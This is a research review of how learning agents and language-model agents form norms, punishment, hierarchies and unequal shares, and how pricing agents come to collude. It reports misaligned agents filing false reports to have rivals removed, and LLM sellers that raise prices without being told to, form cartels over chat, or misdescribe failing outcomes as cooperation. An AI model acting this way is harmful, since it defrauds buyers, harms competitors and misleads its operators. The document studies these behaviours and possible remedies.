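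The internal bonus again gives agents a reason to punish, this time by rewarding them for siding with the group. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) shows that agents can learn what a norm requires without any punishment. Its agents inferred shared rules by watching experienced agents, and converged on common rules even when none existed at the start. But they complied with whatever norms they inferred, so the study does not explain why an agent without that disposition would obey.

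### When the punishers get punished

Language models have already learned from human text to associate cheating with punishment. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either took a test honestly for about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. The program then announced who had cheated, and the agents took turns to speak. A speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 away from another agent. Each agent's prompt gave it scores out of seven for boldness and vengefulness.

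Agents punished most often when both traits were high, but the ten runs in that group differed greatly. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished because the others judged that they were disrupting order.

Horiguchi and colleagues call this retaliation a kind of metanorm, but it works in the opposite direction from Axelrod's, in which agents punish others for failing to punish. They describe no runs in which agents did that. In these two runs, an agent that punished a cheat could lose 20 points for punishing and another 90 to retaliation, while an agent that ignored the cheat lost nothing by doing so. Agents retaliated with the same command that could have deterred cheating, which protected the cheats.

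Starting conditions also affected the outcome. In another version, short written personalities replaced the two scores, and personalities that earned more passed to the next generation. Cheats quickly disappeared in two of five trials and made up a large share of the population at the end of a third. Five trials are too few to show how often either outcome occurs, but they suggest that the same rules can support opposite norms.

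Models that reason at length may be less willing to cooperate. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied a public goods game in which players could sanction one another. According to Anagnou and Salge, some conventional models sustained high cooperation in this game, while OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less. Perhaps a model that can work out that contributing lowers its own payoff can also work out that sanctioning does, but the cooperation rates alone cannot confirm this. The option to punish does not reliably help other models either, since it backfired for some in Bin Tareaf's benchmark and in the donor game.

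### A shared lake without a payoff table

In most of these games, researchers tell the language models exactly what each action earns, so a model might recognise the game and recall how it should end. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld this information. Their agents fished a shared lake and had to infer the consequences of fishing and punishing from what happened to them and their peers. Each round, agents chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish a peer, saw how others were doing, and voted on a norm written in ordinary language.

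After each harvest, a stock of *R* fish grows by *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*), where *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. At that level, with *K* = 100 and ten agents, a harsh lake (*r* = 0.2) can supply 0.5 fish per agent each round and a rich one (*r* = 0.6) can supply 1.5. Agents also had to eat a fixed amount. A run ended if the stock collapsed or any agent starved, so agents could fail by harvesting too little as well as too much.

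Gupta and colleagues first tested simple rule-based agents. Cooperation collapsed sooner when they disabled punishment after round 15 than when they left it on. They then ran seven language models for up to 50 rounds. In the harsh lake, the larger models generally survived longer when their starting norms were altruistic, such as preserving the lake for future generations. In the rich lake, groups of smaller models with altruistic norms sometimes starved even though fish were plentiful. DeepSeek-R1 did best there, often lasting almost all 50 rounds, partly because it raised its fishing targets cautiously.

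The researchers also removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups that could neither vote nor see their peers' results survived an average of 16.2 rounds. Groups that could only see peers' results averaged 17.6 rounds, and groups that could only vote averaged 27.1. Voting helped some models much more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

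These comparisons show the value of an explicit shared norm, but none included language-model groups without punishment. The evidence that punishment sustained cooperation comes only from the rule-based agents, whose programmed responses largely determine the result. Running the language models with punishment disabled would be a simple test of whether their cooperation lasts without it.

### When punishing a rival pays

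A platform can solve the second-order problem by letting agents report violations and imposing the penalties itself. But if the agents compete, an agent benefits from reporting a rival that is then penalized, so agents may report too much instead of too little.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that agents abuse an enforcement system even when nobody tells them to. They simulated marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Half the agents in each population came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. In the simplest system, any report permanently removed the reported agent.

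In the marketing and chatbot settings, the misaligned agents filed many false reports, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. An agent competing for votes or users gains from removing any rival, but in a fishery the most damaging rival is the one that overfishes, so even a self-interested agent has reason to report honestly.

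Checking reports helps, but a liar whose report fails can simply file another. Removing agents whose reports fail the check deters this, but it also removes honest agents that make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt instead gave each reporter a reliability score,

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty),

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed a check. In the simple version, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. In the escalating version, the first adds *k*, the second 2*k*, the third 3*k*, and so on. An agent with three valid and three false reports has a reliability of 5/9, or 0.56, in the simple version, and 5/24, or 0.21, in the escalating one with *k* = 3. The system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least two thirds, so it takes two such reporters to trigger a check in the simple version and four in the escalating one.

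The next table shows how well each system singled out violators when the bad actors were the fine-tuned agents. A score of 1 means removals were no better than random.

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
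| Escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. Its main advantage is that a false report, which may be an honest mistake, reduces the reporter's influence without removing it. However, all the checks depend on a small language model, which the simulated agents did not try to fool directly.

### Enforcement protects whatever rule is in place

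Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, a result that Anagnou and Salge use to explain why similar groups can enforce different customs. To see why, suppose the delivery agents in the parking example must also stop and flash their lights at each corner, which lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and helps nobody. If breaking this rule carries the same penalty of 9, obeying is better once the chance of punishment exceeds one ninth. For the parking ban, the threshold is one third, so the pointless rule is easier to enforce than the useful one because agents give up less by obeying it.

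A metanorm can sustain a rule whether or not the rule does any good, because an agent loses 2 points by enforcing it and risks losing 9 by failing to. A rule that some agents must always give way to others can persist in the same way. Even the agents that lose by it may enforce it if they expect to be punished for not doing so. Pricing agents that answer a price cut with a price war are also enforcing a norm, at their customers' expense.

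The amount of punishment is a poor measure of whether a norm is worth having, since a credible threat rarely has to be carried out. Removing punishment to see whether the norm collapses is not a sufficient test either, because a useful parking ban would collapse as well as a harmful rule. A better test is to compare the rewards of everyone affected with and without the norm, counting the losses from enforcement. In the berry experiment, the taboo on poison passes this test, since groups with it earned more reward than groups with no taboo, even after losses from punishment. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry passes only in the middle of training, while the agents are still learning to punish.

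## When does repeated interaction produce hierarchy and unequal shares?

A rule that some agents must always yield can last even if nobody deliberately enforces it, as when one delivery agent always went first past the parked van. The stakes are higher in the game of chicken, where each agent either pushes ahead or yields, and they collide if both push ahead.

| | B yields | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
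| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A pushes** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

If B pushes, A does better to yield and lose 2 than to push and lose 10. If B yields, A does better to push. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, "A pushes, B yields" and the reverse. Both are stable and efficient, giving the pair a total of 3, more than any other outcome, but the two players' payoffs are very unequal.

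Past contests can determine which equilibrium the agents play. B should yield if it expects A to push more than 5/13 (about 38%) of the time. If A happened to push in most of their early meetings, B does better by yielding from then on, and A then does better by continuing to push.

### Pecking orders among reinforcement learners

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used these payoffs to test whether agents would form a pecking order, as hens do. They trained 300 populations of six agents. In each episode, the program paired the agents at random for one round of chicken. Each agent saw only its opponent's ID number and learned only from the payoffs.

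An agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent is the share of their meetings in which it pushes. Rachum and colleagues called an agent dominant if its aggressiveness exceeded its opponent's by more than 0.55. An agent that pushes 90% of the time dominates one that pushes 10% of the time, but if two agents take turns pushing, both score 0.5, so neither dominates.

The populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. Six agents can form 720 strict rankings, and 300 random draws from these would produce about 246 different ones, so which agents ranked highest seems to have been arbitrary. Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each pair had settled its contest independently, about 98% of hierarchies would contain a cycle. The contests must therefore have influenced one another, probably because each agent used a single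 network against all its opponents, so a habit of pushing against one carried over to the rest.

These hierarchies are largely self-enforcing. When a subordinate pushes against a dominant agent, the dominant agent usually pushes too and both lose 10, whereas the subordinate would have lost only 2 by yielding. The dominant agent pushes because its partner normally yields, so it needs no separate reason to punish, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem.

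Agents could also pass a hierarchy on. Rachum and colleagues placed two trained agents with four untrained ones, which took over the identifying numbers of the agents they replaced. In the median case, 80% of the relationships among the four newcomers matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents had never learned how the newcomers should treat each other, but they yielded to agents with some numbers and pushed against agents with others, which could have taught some newcomers to be bold and others to be timid. If the two trained agents were chosen at random, at least one would rank between the two newcomers in half of the newcomer pairs, on average. If those pairs matched the original hierarchy and the others were left to chance, 75% of relationships would match, close to the observed figure.

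Rankings weakened when agents could not recognise their opponents. The more often the researchers replaced the identifying number with a random one, the smaller the differences in aggressiveness became. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

The agents had no record of who had yielded last, so they could not have taken turns. The experiment shows that a ranking can replace fighting among learning agents, but it does not show that they would form a ranking if they could also share equally.

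### How an irrelevant tag creates classes

A label shared by a whole group can have the same effect as an individual's identity. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that divide a resource by each demanding a Low (30%), Medium (50%) or High (70%) share. If the two demands add up to 100% or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing. The model repeats these steps:

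1. Pick two agents at random.
2. Each agent uses fictitious play to predict the other's demand from those of its last *m* opponents.
3. Each makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, except that with a small probability it picks one at random.
4. Each adds the other's demand to its memory and forgets the oldest one.

If a share *h* of the demands an agent remembers are High and a share *l* are Low, the agent expects 30 from demanding Low, 50(1 − *h*) from Medium and 70*l* from High. An agent that remembers five High, three Medium and two Low demands expects 30, 25 and 14, so it demands Low. Low has a higher expected payoff than Medium when more than 40% of remembered demands are High.

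When the agents all looked alike, they either learned to split the resource equally or got stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state. In that state, agents averaged only about a quarter of the resource each, and there were no classes because every agent switched between demanding High and Low.

The researchers then gave 50 agents a dark tag and 50 a light one. The tags had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents kept separate memories for the two groups. After 225 periods in one run, agents split equally within each group, but dark agents demanded High from light agents, who demanded Low.

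Chance can start this process if some light agents meet unusually many dark agents that demand High. Once High demands make up more than 40% of a light agent's memories of dark agents, the light agent starts demanding Low from them. The dark agents' memories then fill with Low demands. If more than five sevenths are Low and the rest are Medium, High becomes a dark agent's best choice, which confirms what the light agents expected. After that, a light agent that demands half from a dark agent gets nothing.

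Without tags, two agents could not tell which of them should demand High. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) finds a similar effect in a hiring market, where equally able workers can earn unequal wages because everyone agrees on who has a credible alternative.

Over very long periods, the equal split is still the more stable state. Axtell and colleagues report that a population with long enough memories, enough agents and rare enough errors will spend almost all its time there. This is partly because it takes more errors to move an agent away from equal splits than to move a dominant agent away from unequal ones. With a memory of 20, an agent used to equal splits switches to Low only after nine High demands. A dominant agent used to Low demands switches to Medium after six Medium ones, because it then expects 50 from Medium and 49 from High.

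However, the time a population takes to reach equal shares grows exponentially with memory length and population size. With a memory of 13, ten agents without tags took more than 100,000 periods on average to leave the fractious state. With a memory of 18, they took about a million. Populations left class systems so rarely that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long it took. They note that people could never have a million such interactions each. Software agents might, but longer memories would delay equality further.

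Whether classes can emerge without an initial bias depends on how agents learn. In *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017), agents tracked their own average profits from each demand instead of their opponents' demands. Classes then never emerged from unbiased starting conditions, but agents reinforced and preserved any existing bias. This is only slightly reassuring for language models, which often start with biases, as the naming games with words for race and gender showed.

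### Group size and speed of learning

In Axtell and colleagues' model, either group is equally likely to end up with the larger share. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, showed that a difference in group size can make the minority more likely to get the smaller share. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found the same in simulations based on Axtell and colleagues' model.

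If one group makes up 10% of a large population and agents meet at random, its members meet the majority in nine of ten meetings, while majority members meet the minority in one of ten. The minority therefore learns how to deal with the majority about nine times as fast as the majority learns how to deal with the minority. Demanding Low is safe because it earns a payoff whatever the partner does. If early experience favours demanding Low, the minority learns to do so, and the majority later learns to take advantage.

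Whether the effect hurts or helps the minority depends on how much a Low demand is worth. Suppose the resource is worth 10 and a Low demand is worth *L*. Against a partner that picks one of the three demands at random, Low earns *L* and High earns (10 − *L*)/3, so Low beats High if *L* is above 2.5. In O'Connor's three-demand simulations, the minority was at a disadvantage when *L* was 3 or more and had a smaller advantage when *L* was 1 or 2.

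The minority did worse when agents were more suspicious of strangers. With a 90% majority and *L* = 3, O'Connor varied how likely agents were to open with High against a group they had never met. As this probability rose, the chance that the majority ended up demanding High rose from 20% to about 85%.

The slower learner, like a fixed extorter, gains because its partner does the adapting. A difference in memory can also produce this advantage. O'Connor cites a proof by Young that the group with the shorter memory gets the worse share in the long run, because it reacts more to the other side's mistakes. For example, suppose agents are used to equal splits but 10% of demands are mistakenly High. At any moment, an agent that remembers five demands has about a 0.9% chance of remembering enough High demands to make Low the better choice. For an agent that remembers 20, the chance is about 0.006%.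 An operator whose agents keep longer records than its rivals' agents do may therefore gain a bargaining advantage without making any threat.

Some evidence suggests that group size affects people too. *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) reports 14 sessions in which a minority group of two people bargained repeatedly with members of a majority group of six. Participants could demand only 4 or 6 out of 10 and did not know that there were groups. In the first 20 rounds, both groups demanded 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority demanded 4 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but the study was small, and participants could not demand 5, which they might otherwise have done.

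### What kind of memory supports equality?

In the game of chicken, agents that take turns yielding get an average payoff of 1.5 each. To do this, they only need to remember who yielded last. They don't need threats, because one agent pushing while the other yields is already an equilibrium of each single meeting.

Simple learners often fail to find this solution. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten Q-learners compete for a prize. An agent that reached it alone took everything, several that arrived together got a small share each, and nobody got anything if all arrived at once. The learners often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the usual measures of fairness, but they took turns less regularly than agents acting at random. Equal totals can hide poor turn-taking. If A wins every day for a hundred days and B wins every day for the next hundred,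 their totals are the same, but each has gone a hundred days with nothing.

Remembering earlier episodes improved turn-taking in the largest groups. On one measure, groups of ten learners scored 92% below random play without this memory and 10% below with it. Groups of five with memory still scored 76% below random play. According to *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), the now outdated GPT-4 also rarely discovered turn-taking in a repeated game where the players wanted to match but preferred different options.

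Inequality also depends on what agents know about their partners. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, 32 learners chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation, exploitation and the number of games played became more unequal across agents when they were shown their partner's identity, and less unequal when they were shown more of the partner's past actions.

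The study attributes this to how much each agent has to learn. Other agents rarely choose a defector, so a defector mostly plays partners it has picked and only needs to learn to defect against them. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which ones to retaliate against. A longer record lets the cooperator respond to a partner's past actions, whoever that partner is. But when agents did not see identities, longer records slowed the spread of cooperation because defectors used them to find agents that never retaliated.

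Remembering who a partner is therefore tends to support rank, while remembering what the partner did can support equality if agents use that memory to take turns or retaliate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that Q-learners in the ultimatum game make fairer offers when they give more weight to past experience and future rewards. The Red King results suggest that this weighting is less helpful when only one side uses it.

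Language models may treat partners unequally after very little history. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the agent named first in a prompt defected more and the one named second cooperated more. The paper suggests that models take the order as a sign of status. If so, the order works like Axtell and colleagues' tags.

Differences between models can have a larger effect. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studied a game in which agents announced whether they would order a cheap or an expensive meal and then placed their orders. A single Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. When the Claude agents announced that they would order cheap meals, Llama ordered a cheap meal, but the Claude agents then ordered expensive ones. A single Claude agent among GPT agents earned the same amount as they did, so being in the minority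 was not enough to cause the gap.

### Is hierarchy worth having for the peace it brings?

Rachum and colleagues hope that AI systems can use hierarchies to coordinate, as animals use them to avoid injury. Their payoffs make it possible to work out who would benefit. If six agents form a strict ranking and meet equally often, their average payoffs per meeting are:

| Top | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Bottom |
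|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2 |

If the agents could not recognise one another and each pushed with the equilibrium probability of 5/13, each would average −0.77. Five of the six therefore do better in the hierarchy, and the group's total payoff is much higher.

In any game of chicken, the bottom agent does worse than an agent that randomises. An agent that randomises sometimes yields when its partner also yields, and then loses nothing, whereas the bottom agent always yields to a push. More harmful collisions do not make the hierarchy better for the bottom agent. If each agent lost 100 in a collision instead of 10, agents that randomised would push only about 5% of the time and lose about 0.1 per meeting, while the bottom agent would still lose 2. The parked van example was different because two agents that held back were also stuck.

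The case for hierarchy is stronger if agents would otherwise fight more than in equilibrium, as they might while still learning. With the original payoffs, even the bottom agent gains from the hierarchy if everyone would otherwise push more than about 52% of the time.

But taking turns prevents just as many fights and gives every agent 1.5. Preventing fights is a good reason to have a rule about who yields, but not to make the same agent yield every time. A delivery agent at the bottom of the hierarchy may not suffer, but its customers would always wait longest.

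The best argument for a ranking is that even strangers can see who should yield, while taking turns requires a record for every pair. An explicit rule can also remove the need for records. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor recommends explicit social rules as one of the best remedies for inequity. For delivery agents, the rule could be that the lower serial number goes first on even dates and the higher one on odd dates, so no agent would stay at the bottom for more than a day or two.

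## When does learned cooperation become price collusion?

A rule about who goes first through a passage mainly affects the agents that use it, but a rule among sellers not to undercut one another also makes their buyers pay more. Keeping prices high is a social dilemma for the sellers, because each gains by cutting its price but all earn more if none does. Collusion is tacit when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to react to a cut. Fisher (2025) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which pricing algorithms learn to avoid competing without being told to.

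### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market that many later studies reused. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of potential buyers who choose the first seller is

e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [1 + e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂))].

The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing. With 100 potential buyers, this formula gives the following results per period.

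| | Prices | Sellers' profits | People who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47, 1.47 | 22.3, 22.3 | 94 |
| Full collusion | 1.93, 1.93 | 33.7, 33.7 | 73 |
| One seller undercuts | 1.66, 1.93 | 41.2, 20.1 | 84 |

The competitive price is the equilibrium when sellers compete for a single period, and the collusive price maximises their joint profit. A price of 1.66 is the best response to a rival that charges 1.93.

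If a price cut permanently ends the collusion, the threshold from the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies. Sellers can sustain the high price if their discount factor δ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. Firms that change prices daily easily meet this threshold, since tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much to them as today's.

### Q-learners and the temporary price war

The sellers in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues were Q-learners with δ = 0.95. Each chose among 15 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous period, so it kept 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of what each price was worth in each situation. After choosing price *a* in situation *s*, earning profit π and arriving in situation *s*′, it updated one estimate:

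new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is the highest value the seller currently estimates for any price in the next situation. The sellers, who could not communicate, started with random prices and gradually experimented less.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (collusive profit − competitive profit),

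which is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, Δ lay between 0.7 and 0.9. At the settings they studied most closely it was 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of about 32 per seller in the table. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further in the next period, which is consistent with punishment but not with a simple drift back to the old price.

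None of the sellers learned to punish a price cut forever. A seller that experiments will eventually cut its price by chance, and permanent punishment would then keep both sellers at low prices.

At typical settings, the sellers' learning took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change per hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment at random for even a fraction of that time.

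### Strategy or incomplete learning?

High prices can also result when sellers have not discovered that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners restricted their output most when they had no memory and ignored the future. Such sellers cannot punish rivals, so they had probably failed to learn rather than learned to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) lists later studies that support this explanation, including two in which too little experimentation led to seemingly collusive prices.

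Calvano and colleagues ran the same controls and got a different result. Without memory, their sellers priced almost competitively. When δ was 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. At their main settings, both sellers played a best response to each other in about half the sessions, and the average seller lost only 0.2% by not playing its best response. Δ rose slightly as δ fell below 0.35, which fits less well, but the researchers attribute this to a side effect of δ on learning.

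Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that whether prices stay high depends on the algorithm. They tested seven other algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB ended near the competitive price. Two UCB sellers stayed close to the maximum price, although either could have earned considerably more by undercutting the other. Their prices stayed high because they failed to learn this, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners punished price cuts, which is good evidence of strategy. Buyers pay the high price in either case, but high prices caused by a failure to learn should disappear once a firm installs a better program, while those sustained by strategy may persist.

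Evidence from real markets is scarcer. According to Lee, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too. This suggests that the programs were responding to each other, but margins alone cannot show whether they had learned to punish price cuts.

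### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and wrote plans for its next turn. They told each agent in its prompt to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

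The researchers compared two wordings of the prompt. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were significantly higher with the first, and profits were close to the full-collusion level. When asked, agents given the first wording also answered correctly that lower prices sell more. The prompt had changed what the agents focused on, so a regulator reading it would find no instruction to collude. The main results also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

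The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Their plans alone are weak evidence of this, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in them mentioned price wars. But Fish and colleagues also reran the simulation from an earlier point, with an agent's plans replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent set substantially higher prices. When they inserted plans about undercutting instead, it set lower prices.

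The retaliation that the agents feared was mild in practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) lists Fish and colleagues' estimates of how the agents responded to each other. With the first wording, a price cut of 0.10 led the rival to cut by about 0.01 in the next period, and the response then faded by about half each period. If both sellers charge 1.90 and one drops to 1.80 for a single period, it gains about 4.0 in profit and loses only about 1.0 of that to retaliation on this scale. These estimates are averages over ordinary price movements, and a large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response. But they suggest that the agents' expectation of retaliation did more to keep prices high than any retaliation they received.

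A seller without those expectations can profit by undercutting a language model that keeps its price high. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a learning algorithm that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced just below the model and took 71% of the total profit over 300 periods. The model gave up its high price after about 200 periods. Language models may therefore collude most easily with rivals that are equally reluctant to cut prices.

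### Differences in patience and information

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same market to test which differences matter. Both sellers must be patient enough for collusion to last, so one impatient seller can end it. Information matters because a seller cannot punish a cut it doesn't notice. If *D* is the profit from undercutting, *C* the collusive profit, *N* the competitive profit and ρ the chance that the rival detects a cut, each seller's discount factor must be at least

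(*D* − *C*) / [*D* − *C* + ρ(*C* − *N*)].

With the profits in the table, this threshold is about 0.4 if the rival notices every cut, 0.57 if it notices half of them and 0.77 if it notices one in five.

Keppo and colleagues then told language models how much to value future profits and hid the rival's past prices from some of them. The table shows the average prices. The competitive price is again 1.47, and the fully collusive price is 1.93.

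| | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both interested only in current profit | 1.47 | 1.05 |

Both kinds of difference lowered prices, as the theory predicts. But "fragility" describes the DeepSeek results much better than the GPT-5-mini results, because mismatched GPT-5-mini pairs still charged more than a cartel would.

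Collusion also weakened with more sellers, though by less than Keppo and colleagues report. Five DeepSeek sellers ended at about 1.51, which is about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, about 1.31. Keppo and colleagues put the gap at 3% because they use the competitive price for two sellers throughout, although the competitive price falls as sellers enter the market. Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the price that maximises their joint profit.

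Pairing a language model with a Q-learner kept prices within 8% of the competitive level, because the Q-learner did not respond to the model's attempts to hold prices steady. Pairing a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices. The larger model set a price early and the smaller one learned to follow it.

Bichler and colleagues found that what an agent sees affects prices more than how it states its own price. Language models that saw the full record of both sellers' prices kept prices high, even when the cheaper seller took the whole market. Models that saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. Changing only the form of the answer, from a single price to a set of probabilities, left prices high, while hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered them much more.

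### Who profits in a mixed market?

Lee put four sellers in this market, each run by an inexpensive model from one of four companies, and tested eleven combinations of models 20 times each. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the fully collusive price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit gain Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
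| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices drifted so high that buyers left. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described the result as stable cooperation. Anyone measuring only profit would mistake both cases for competition.

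Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models. All three two-model markets that included Gemini had a higher profit gain than the average for the same two models in single-model markets. The differences for individual two-model mixtures are statistically weak, but the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

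In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini pushed prices up but gained less than DeepSeek. Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and this small difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%, so the undercutters kept their advantage. This is further evidence that language models can sustain high prices with little punishment.

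### Warnings, damages and new competitors

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using Fish and colleagues' prompts. The collusion index here is based on prices instead of profits, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the collusive price. The results are for the prompt wording that produced higher prices.

| | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
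| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The damages equalled the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price. Agents did not know this formula and saw only their lower profits. The remedy worked well, but the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate it from cost and demand data, which firms have good reason to misreport. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even though Garra compared the resulting prices with a lower benchmark to allow for the extra competition. Each result comes from only seven runs.

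A prompt can have a much stronger effect on other models. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, pairs of patient agents charged about 1.04, barely more than the product costs to make. At that price, each would earn about 2 per period instead of the 22 it would earn at the competitive price. A firm has little reason to give its agent such an instruction, and a regulator could not easily check whether it had.

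### What competition law reaches

Lee notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. If two firms independently install pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating, there may be no agreement to prosecute, even if buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

The law can more easily reach firms that share information. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company that sells pricing software to landlords, led to a proposed settlement in November 2025. Keppo and colleagues explain that the settlement targets the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing algorithms. Their experiments support the reasoning behind it, since prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's history. But those histories consisted of posted prices, which online sellers can often collect from public pages, so a rule about nonpublic data would leave them available.

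Agents that can send messages may leave clearer evidence of an agreement. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulation in which models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices, without being told to collude. A prosecutor would have the messages as evidence, but would still have to show that the firms were responsible for what their agents wrote.

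Firms may not be able to plead ignorance of how their pricing technology works. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands that technology. The speech indicates what prosecutors expect, but illegal collusion still requires an agreement.

Dropping that requirement would make it hard to decide whom to hold liable. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule against raising prices first would apply to the Gemini sellers, which gained less than the rivals that followed them. A rule aimed at the most profitable seller would apply to one that had only undercut the others.

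### Who bears the cost?

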